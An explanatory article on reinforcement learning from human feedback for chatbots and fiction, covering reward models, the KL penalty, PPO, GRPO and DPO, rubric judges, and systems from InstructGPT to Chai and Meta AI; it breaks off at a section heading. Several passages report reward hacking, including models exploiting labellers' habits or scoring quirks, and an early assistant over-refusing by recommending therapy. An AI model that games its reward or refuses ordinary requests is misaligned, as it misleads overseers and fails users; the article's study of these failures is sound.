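# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in dialogue systems and creative writing

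## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train it to predict huge amounts of existing text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to answer a question or end a story well. In RLHF, people read pairs of replies and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write replies that the second model predicts people would prefer. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, and Anthropic and Google used versions of it to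 train Claude and Gemini.

Reinforcement learning is older and more general than RLHF. A program tries something, receives a number for how well it did, and adjusts itself to make higher numbers more likely. In mathematics or programming, another program can produce the number by comparing an answer with the known one or running the code against tests. Conversation and fiction mostly lack such a check. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letters, but nobody knows how to write code that checks whether the poem is good. Jokes, messages of condolence and the endings of ghost stories present the same problem. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) calls tasks of this kind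 "fuzzy".

People can often recognise what they want even when they can neither define it nor produce it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability to develop the modern method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. One of their goals was to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, but they had no obvious formula for scoring one. They showed a person pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a model to the person's choices and used it to supply the reward. About an hour of the person's time was enough to teach the robot the backflip, and the researchers judged the result by watching it.

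### Why people compare instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and later work on text and pictures mostly supports this. Scoring requires a reader to apply the same standard across hundreds of items, which comparing two texts does not. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) applies this reasoning to chatbots. Experts read two dialogues and chose the one that would make them more likely to talk to the chatbot again. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

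Studies that directly compare the two formats are rarer. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a 2007 experiment in which annotators took longer and agreed less when they scored outputs on a fixed scale than when they ranked the same outputs. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were faster and more consistent when they compared captions than when they rated them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts agreed more when they compared paintings in pairs than when they scored them. This was true for all five qualities they judged, and the difference was greatest for overall quality. These are small studies, and two of them concern pictures. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern in *QuRating* (2024), where researchers asked it to judge the writing style of a set of documents and compared the resulting order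 with their own. The rank correlation was 0.79 when the model compared documents two at a time and 0.61 when it scored each from 1 to 10.

A choice between two replies doesn't show whether either was good, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the less bad of the two. Some labelling interfaces also record how strongly the person prefers one reply. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale, but the company reduced the ratings to a simple choice between the two replies before training on them.

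### The pipeline

The standard procedure has four steps, and InstructGPT is the best-documented early example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started from GPT-3, a base model, and hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. The contractors wrote example replies to prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them by training on about 13,000 such prompts. Many of the prompts came from users of an earlier version. The researchers illustrate a typical prompt with a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. Imitation teaches the model to respond like an assistant, but it requires people who can write well, and it trains the model toward one reply without showing what makes another reply worse. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model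 from this stage as the reference model, which they use to measure how far later training has moved the model.

In the second step, people produce preference pairs, which record which of two replies to the same prompt a person preferred. Ouyang and colleagues saved effort by asking labellers to rank between four and nine replies at a time. Ranking four replies yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. Labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of the pairs, so even a perfect imitation of one labeller would often contradict another.

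The third step uses these choices to train a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the last layer of the fine-tuned language model, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. They trained this network to give the preferred reply in each pair the higher number. It predicted the choices of the labellers whose data it was trained on 72% of the time. When they trained it on four groups of labellers and tested it on a fifth, its accuracy fell only to 70%, which suggests that it had learned more than the preferences of individual labellers, at least within one team of contractors.

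Reinforcement learning is the last step, and it requires no new human labels. The language model, now called the policy because it is a rule that gives each possible reply a probability, writes replies to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model, trained on people's choices, scores these replies, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. In the InstructGPT study's evaluation, human labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

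Developers can repeat the process with new comparisons of the improved policy's replies. Lambert considers this important because every model has its own patterns of phrasing, and a reward model works best on text similar to its training data. There is little public evidence for this, however.

### From choices to a reward

A list of choices contains no numbers, and the reward model has to supply one for each reply. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score r and that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is

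P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose reply A has a reward of 1.2 and reply B a reward of 0.2. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.2) is 1.22, and 3.32 divided by their sum is 0.73. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 5.2 and 4.2 would also give 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

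Training uses the formula to infer scores from people's choices. For each preference pair, the reward model computes the probability of the choice the person made, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the labeller chose A in the example, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is 1.31, and the update pushes the two scores closer together. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at values that make the predicted percentages fit the observed choices as closely as possible. The model can thus infer the strength of a preference from how often people make each choice, even though no single comparison records it.

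The formula places all replies to a prompt on a single scale from worse to better. A predicted 73% chance that a reader prefers reply A to reply B may mean that each reader leans mildly towards A, or that about three quarters of readers firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The reward is the same in both cases, which hardly matters for a bug report but might for a poem. Christiano and colleagues noticed that people make careless errors even when one option is plainly better. The formula does not allow for this, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

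### How far to push the policy

A policy that simply maximised the reward would put all its probability on whichever reply the reward model scored highest, including replies that score well by accident. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise: average r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here y is a reply, and π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the replies that the policy writes. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets the penalty per nat. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy to the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the policy's replies.

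The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each reply's probability under the reference model is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. The result is then divided by Z, the sum of these products over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The same two replies have rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, and in this example the reference model writes each of them half the time. With β = 0.5, the reward difference of 1 becomes a difference of 2 in the exponent, so the better reply becomes exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the worse one, and its share rises from 50% to 88%. With β = 0.1, it becomes exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely, and its share passes 99.9%. The divergence from the reference model is 0.33 nats in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

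With β = 1, the policy would produce the better reply 73% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. Any lower β makes the policy favor that reply more strongly than readers do. The other reply, which 27% of readers prefer, appears 12% of the time at β = 0.5 and almost never at β = 0.1. The penalty slows this loss of variety but does not prevent it, and it is a recurrent problem with the method.

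In the formula, the result also depends on the reference model. If that model wrote the worse reply a hundred times as often as the better one, the better reply would reach a probability of only 7% at β = 0.5, but 99.5% at β = 0.1. A reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. In principle, then, RLHF only changes the probabilities of replies the model could already write, though there are so many possible replies that this can still change its output a great deal.

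### Ways of getting there

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because the number of possible replies is astronomical. Practical methods approach the optimum indirectly.

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without training the language model. The developer samples n replies, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the two-reply example, best-of-2 returns the better reply 75% of the time, since it fails only when both samples are the worse reply, and best-of-10 returns it 99.9% of the time. Because the language model does not change, the sampling must be repeated for every answer, which takes n times as much computation.

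Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, samples replies from the current policy and compares their rewards with those predicted by another network, the value model. It raises the probability of a reply's tokens if the reward is higher than predicted and lowers it if the reward is lower. PPO also clips each update to limit how far a single batch of replies can move the policy.

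The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and forecasting the reward is hard because the reward arrives only when the reply is complete. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that needs no value model. The policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and the group's average reward replaces the forecast. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus this average. If four replies score 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.6, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. The algorithm makes the first reply more probable and the last two less probable, and leaves the second alone. The original version also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which some later users omit, and applies the KL penalty separately instead of subtracting it from the reward.

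Comparing replies within a group suits a reward model well, because the model is trained on preference pairs, which also compare replies to the same prompt. The method needs a reasonable number of replies per prompt. DeepSeek sampled 64 for each question, and Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO. When all the replies in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

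Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model as well. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact optimum and solved it for the reward, which gives

r(y) = β × log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β × log Z

Any policy therefore implies a reward, namely how much more probable it has made each reply than the reference model did. The term with Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, and since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, the term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the policy, the reference model and a preference pair:

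loss = −log σ(β × log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β × log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. The example confirms the algebra. A policy that has moved from 50–50 to 88–12 with β = 0.5 implies a reward gap of 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12), which is 1, the gap from which the calculation began.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. DPO resembles ordinary supervised learning and needs no sampling during training, which explains much of its appeal to teams with small budgets.

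A drawback of basic DPO is that it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. As training changes the model, those pairs no longer reflect the responses it would produce. DeepSeek's researchers tested a related contrast on math problems whose answers a rule could check. They trained one model on its own fresh samples and another on samples from the starting model. The two did about equally well early on, but the model trained on fresh samples did clearly better later. The experiment used neither DPO nor human preferences, but its result is consistent with Lambert's advice to collect comparisons on the current model's output.

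### Judges and rubrics

All of these methods need a source of judgements, and human judgements are expensive. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks and much of the early data unusable. Many teams therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a person. It can grade thousands of replies in the time a labeller takes to read a few. However, *RankBuffer* (2026) cites findings that LLM judges' verdicts depend on the order in which the texts appear and on how wordy they are.

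A rubric gives the judge a more definite basis for scoring. It is a written list of criteria, such as whether a story's ending follows from its events or whether each character speaks in a distinct voice. The judge checks the criteria, and the results add up to a score. Researchers first used rubrics to evaluate finished models. According to *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), they then began using the scores as rewards, often with GRPO, hoping to repeat on open-ended tasks the success that checkable answers had brought in mathematics.

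Ye and Benton measured how much a rubric can add by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write 1,000-word stories, with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100. When the small model judged its own stories using only the expert's grading instructions, it achieved 8% of that gain before the expert's scores began to fall. Rubrics that the strong model wrote after studying both sets of grades raised this to as much as 35%, with about one fiftieth as many expert gradings as direct training. Fine-tuning the small judge on the expert's full written critiques reached around 80%, with up to 20 times fewer gradings than direct training. The rubrics evidently conveyed only part of the expert's judgement. Language models supplied both the reward and the measurement, so these results may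 not hold for human readers.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on rubrics alone, because a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while a model trained on people's choices can pick up qualities that nobody managed to list. They add that psychiatrists agree poorly about chatbot replies even when they share a calibrated rubric. However, preference reward models are notoriously prone to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving, and Baldo and colleagues concede that checkable rewards hold up under much longer training. To address this, they keep the preference model and have an LLM judge subtract penalties for bad habits as these appear.

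### Preference models in 2026

Checkable rewards have become the standard for mathematics and code. Human preferences still shape training for chat and creative writing, but often through a different kind of reward model. This generative reward model is a language model that reads the replies, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning on preference pairs, rewarding it whenever its verdict matches the person's choice. This training on human choices distinguishes it from an ordinary LLM judge.

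*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, says that generative reward models generalise better than traditional Bradley–Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the score without improving the reply. NVIDIA trained its generative reward model on HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences, on votes from the public comparison site Arena, and on synthetic safety data. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it added more recently collected human preferences, taught the reward model to follow written principles on matters such as safety, and ended reinforcement learning with a stage devoted to RLHF alone. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model compares every pair of replies that the policy samples for a prompt.

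*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) combines the two traditions. Its engineers trained a separate "alignment teacher" for conversation, mainly by RLHF and partly on new human preferences. The reward model scores each reply on several rubrics by comparing it with a fixed reply from Google's open model Gemma 4, and the reward is the mean of these scores. Super, the larger of the two released models, then learned from this teacher and from others for reasoning, vision and tool use.

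DeepSeek has moved further from human labels. On tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces reward models that output only a number with a generative reward model that uses rubrics. The model being trained also judges the responses, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. The company reports that a small, varied set of human annotations was enough. This makes the system easier to extend to new tasks, but the rewards depend more on the model's own judgments. *GLM-5* (2026), on another Chinese model, combines fixed rules with both ordinary and generative reward models and uses replies by human experts as examples of natural style.

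Storytelling has followed the same course on a smaller scale. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a generative reward model partly on human preferences between stories, then used it as the reward for a story-writing policy. The evaluator in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) agrees with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs not used in training. Those pairs were existing stories, however, and the figure may not hold for stories written by a policy trained to score highly. Older Bradley–Terry models are also still used. Baldo and colleagues used one trained on readers' preferences between stories and another, for counselling, trained on clinical psychologists' annotations.

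## How was it first applied to conversation and storytelling?

Researchers first applied reinforcement learning to conversation in telephone systems. From the late 1990s they built programs that talked with callers to do narrow tasks, such as reading out email, and that learned from how each call ended. NJFun, which Satinder Singh and colleagues described in 2002, told callers about things to do in New Jersey. It chose among a few moves, such as asking an open question or checking what it had heard. Each call ended with a score for whether the caller had got what they asked for, and moves that tended to lead to successful calls became more frequent.

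This works when a conversation has a task that can succeed or fail. Even then, people usually had to design the possible situations, moves and reward by hand for each new subject, as Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*. Small talk has no task to complete, and a chatbot can say almost anything.

### Rewards written by hand

Li and colleagues tried to write a reward for open-ended chat by hand. Many chatbots of the time learned from film subtitles by predicting the next line. "I don't know" can follow almost any line, so these bots said it very often. When two copies talked to each other, they could get stuck repeating "See you later".

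The researchers defined good conversation with three formulas. The first penalised a line if it was likely to draw one of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". The second penalised a speaker for saying much the same thing twice in a row. The third, which counted for half the total reward, measured coherence. A reply scored well if the earlier lines made it probable and if one could also guess the previous line from it, which is hard to do from a stock phrase. No people took part in the training, in which two copies of the model talked to each other for up to five turns. Training made a line more probable if the rest of the conversation earned a high reward.

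Crowdworkers compared the new model with an earlier system built only for coherence. They preferred the new model's simulated conversations 72% of the time and the older system's 12%, with the rest tied. For single replies the split was only 40% to 36%, which fits a reward designed to keep a conversation going. The new model's simulated conversations also lasted longer, 4.5 turns instead of 3.4. This is weaker evidence because the test ended a conversation when a speaker used one of eight stock phrases or repeated itself, and the reward had penalised much the same things.

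The hand-written reward formulas missed some problems. The repetition penalty compared only a speaker's consecutive turns, so it did not catch longer loops, and in one conversation the two copies of the model kept asking each other's name and age. The model also sometimes changed the subject abruptly and tended to end its lines with a question. Li and colleagues concluded that such formulas cannot cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ideally people should provide the system's rewards.

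### Rewards from people's reactions

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues derived rewards from what people typed, because asking people to rate every reply is slow. They put more than 40 chatbots online and over several months collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. Software measured how positive the user's messages were, whether their mood improved, how long they kept chatting, how many words they typed and how often they wrote "ha". The researchers also rewarded replies that asked a question or were close in meaning to the user's message. Companies such as Chai later used similar user signals in live products.

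The researchers wanted to train on the stored conversations alone, so that they could test a bot before anyone talked to it. This is harder than learning by trial and error. Their algorithm estimated how much reward would follow each of the 20,000 words the bot could say next. The estimates were little better than guesses for words that rarely appeared in a similar place in the stored conversations, and some were far too high. Because the algorithm favoured the words with the highest estimates, it favoured those it had overestimated. Trying these words on people would soon have corrected the errors, but the training used only old conversations.

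Jaques and colleagues started from a model trained on ordinary dialogue and used a KL penalty to keep the bot close to it. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question in every turn and filled every reply to the maximum length, with lines such as "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". With the penalty, it wrote recognisable English and became polite and cheerful.

Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, variety, relevance and empathy. The best bot trained with the penalty scored a total of 14.7 out of 35, and the best without it scored 11.9. The trained bots drew more of the reactions they were rewarded for than the original model, which had no reinforcement learning, but people did not rate their quality any higher. The researchers thought this was because the rewards did not fully cover what makes a conversation good.

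The researchers also trained bots on one signal at a time. The bot rewarded for positive sentiment got the best total, 15.4, while the bots trained on laughter and on up and down votes both got 13.0. The margins of error were about 1.5 points, so the order is uncertain. Laughter was extremely rare, and people seldom voted even though the researchers had told them to.

### Continuing a story in a requested style

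*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) combined a pretrained language model, a reward model trained on people's choices, and PPO with a KL penalty. The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that they had trained further on books. Paid labellers read a short book excerpt and four possible continuations, each about a sentence long. In one task they chose the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in another the most "vividly descriptive".

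About 5,000 choices were enough for each task. The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new excerpts, with three labellers voting on each. The labellers preferred the trained model to the starting model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement, and neither did collecting new choices as the model changed. This is surprising because the labellers often disagreed. Two of them picked the same happiest continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

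Ziegler and colleagues also tried a reward for happiness that took less human effort, a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. In 77% of comparisons, labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained with the classifier, presumably because happy scenes in novels have little in common with positive product reviews.

In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station. The starting model had one of them ask to speak to an officer, while the trained model had the constable stand up and smile, "obviously pleased to see them". The labellers judged the mood of a sentence, which is far easier than judging a story. The researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed it in a test with the review classifier, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!"

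The labellers who judged the final models came from the same company as those whose choices had trained the models. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", because a model can score well by exploiting the labellers' habits. Something like this may have happened when they applied the method to summaries. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some labellers had checked for copying as a quick way to judge whether a summary was accurate.

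In a well-known accident during the same project, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people would like least. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the change also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural language. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

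### Learning from critiques of stories

Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, used written criticism instead of choices between two continuations, which don't show why someone preferred one. Their reward model, CARP, learned from about 1.4 million critiques of passages in more than 80,000 stories. It learned to match each passage with the critique written about it and not with critiques of other passages. It could then score how well a new passage fitted a requested trait, such as vivid imagery.

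The researchers used this score as the reward for a small GPT-2 model that wrote passages of up to 60 tokens. At first, the model learned to exploit the score for some traits, and its writing collapsed. For others it learned nothing, because CARP gave most passages similar, middling scores. Castricato and colleagues therefore grouped the critiques by subject and chose six distinct traits: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting. They retrained CARP to tell these apart, using 1,000 examples of each. A similar version scored whether a character was good, neutral or evil, but its labels came from another language model, GPT-J, rather than people.

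Twenty-five people then read passages from several systems and picked the trait each passage showed from a list. With six traits, they picked the intended one 62% of the time for the trained model and 49% for GPT-NeoX, a model more than 20 times as large whose prompt named the trait. Guessing would give 17%. For good, neutral and evil characters, they were right 68% of the time for the trained model and 46% for GPT-NeoX, where guessing would give 33%. The model trained with the simpler version of the reward reached 53% on the six traits and 51% on the three, so retraining CARP helped in both cases.

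The researchers describe their system as "preferred" to the larger model, but they never asked readers which passages they liked. One sample of vivid imagery describes a creature's glow "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness", and a reader could easily recognize the vivid imagery without thinking the sentence was good. The researchers also did not test the version of the story model from before reinforcement learning, so the study cannot show how much the training improved it.

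### InstructGPT

In 2022, developers used this kind of training for assistants that responded to almost anything a user might type. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. About 46% asked for open-ended writing, 11% for brainstorming and 8% for chat. Question answering and classification, which dominated the public datasets of the time, made up only about 18%. This difference may explain why labellers preferred InstructGPT's replies almost 80% of the time to those of GPT-3 versions trained on two such datasets.

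The 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, which is a better measure of what the human comparisons and reinforcement learning added. It won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt. Labellers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Most of these judgements came from labellers who had supplied the training data, but a group who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

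One prompt the researchers picked to illustrate the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 answered with three more requests for stories, since one request often follows another in a list. InstructGPT wrote the story, but it also made new kinds of mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false premise and offered several theories. It also hedged on simple questions, which the researchers suspected was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about the limits of a model's knowledge.

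For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had originally used to train GPT-3.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), describes how Anthropic's researchers collected comparisons in live conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model that offered two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the one they chose as more helpful. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. The crowdworkers' choices matched those of Anthropic's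 own researchers only about 63% of the time.

To keep the reward model accurate as the policy improved, Bai and colleagues retrained both about once a week for five weeks. Each time, they had crowdworkers compare responses from the newest policies and added these comparisons to the old ones before retraining. They used several versions of the policy at once, partly because reinforcement learning had made each one's responses less varied.

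Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final models both to the starting model and to models trained only on the earlier comparisons. But the final models also had more data and better settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test. They trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only comparisons of the starting model's replies, while the other used equal parts from the starting model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly retraining. Crowdworkers preferred the second. There is little other public evidence that comparisons of improved replies are worth collecting, although this test cannot separate the effects of weekly retraining and best-of-n sampling.

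The researchers also hired professional writers to compose ideal replies, and crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution about this result because many of the writers' questions were easy ones that suited the model. The crowdworkers were not expected to check facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. An early version of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to the harmlessness data, for which crowdworkers had always picked the worse reply in each comparison. The model therefore learned what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully. Refusing was easy to learn and scored well. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly fixed the problem.

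### Sparrow and its rules

DeepMind's Sparrow addressed both vague standards and unchecked facts. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) replaced the general idea of harm with 23 specific rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on claiming to have feelings. Each participant received one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then judged whether it had. These judgements were used to train a reward model that predicted whether a conversation broke a given rule.

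Other participants chose the best of several possible next lines in a conversation with Sparrow, and their choices trained a separate reward model for general quality. Reinforcement learning then used both reward models. Sparrow could also search Google and show an extract from the results beside its answer, so that people judging a factual claim could check it against the extract.

Sparrow was built from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which was given a prompt that showed it how to behave in a conversation. Participants preferred Sparrow's replies to those of the prompted Chinchilla, and Sparrow was much harder to trick into breaking a rule. When people tried, it broke the rule in 8% of conversations. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, participants found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

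The rules applied to individual conversations, but some problems appear only across many. Glaese and colleagues found that their training could worsen bias between social groups even as the model followed the rules better. They did not intend the list of rules to be complete, and said it would need much expansion before use in a real product.

Writing rules and paying people to test them takes a lot of work, and by the end of the year Anthropic was using a model for part of it. *Constitutional AI* (2022) still used human comparisons to make an assistant helpful, but had a language model judge harm.

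## What happens when users' own behaviour is the reward?

Paid labellers and LLM judges stand in for the people who will use a chatbot. A company with a live product can observe directly whether those people keep chatting, ask for a different reply, tap a heart or a thumbs-down, or come back the next day. These signals cost little to collect, and a popular app produces millions of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) add that labellers follow guidelines written by researchers, and that their judgements "may not reflect the priorities of everyday users".

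User signals are harder to learn from than labellers' choices. Jaques and colleagues found that explicit reactions are rare. Leaving is common but ambiguous, since a user may stop because the reply was dull or because they had to go. A signal also usually concerns a single reply, with no second one to compare it with, so the reward model is often a classifier that estimates the probability that a reply will draw a particular reaction. Preference pairs cancel out anything the two replies share, such as the topic or the user's mood. Without that comparison, a classifier can predict heart reactions fairly well by recognising affectionate conversations, without learning which replies are better.

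### Chai and the length of conversations

Chai is an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained further on novels because ordinary conversational data made it bland. The reward models were mostly small versions of GPT-2. In the main experiments, a reply counted as a success if the user sent another message (two in later experiments) and as a failure if the conversation ended sooner.

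At each turn, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, which is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but the study still tested whether users' behaviour could supply a useful reward.

The researchers measured the effect with A/B tests, randomly assigning users to different versions of the product and comparing their behaviour. With a reward model trained on 12 million replies, users sent 51% more messages per conversation than with no reward model. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the improvement, while a reward model ten times as large added only 5. Delaying each reply by a second cut conversation length by 3%, so the measure also depends on things other than what the bot writes.

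A longer test followed new users for 30 days and compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different. The test measured retention, the share of users still active on day 30, with margins of error of about 4.5 points.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
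| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward for continued chatting produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. Irvine and colleagues write in their summary that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, which "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. But in the test that measured both, the version with the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only 17%. Both measures are called engagement, but a company that trains for one may get little of the other.

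Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies with one to four stars. About 84% of the ratings were four stars, which left little to learn from. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, well within the margin of error. A model trained only to avoid one-star replies lengthened them by 8.7%.

### Meta's Love reactions

Meta's study used a rarer and more deliberate signal. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because, of the reactions they examined, hearts best predicted retention. When hearts' share of a new user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up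 went with 5% higher odds. These are only correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both tap hearts and come back.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on one million messages, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. In ordinary traffic, a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart, so they selected data in which 10% of the messages had one.

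Meta checked the reward model by having it score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, then comparing the average scores with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. The score is therefore useful for screening new models before release, but Meta had not trained any of the ten to raise it. A model trained to do so may learn to get higher scores without earning more hearts.

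A later Meta study found that such predictions can fail even without that pressure. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours and compared its scores with A/B test results. Among 113 comparisons from eight tests, the raw score confidently predicted the wrong direction 31 times, always when the models came from different capability tiers. Adjusting the score for tier eliminated these errors. Anyone using the raw score as a reward would sometimes have favoured the model that engaged people less.

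### How a chatbot learned to say goodbye

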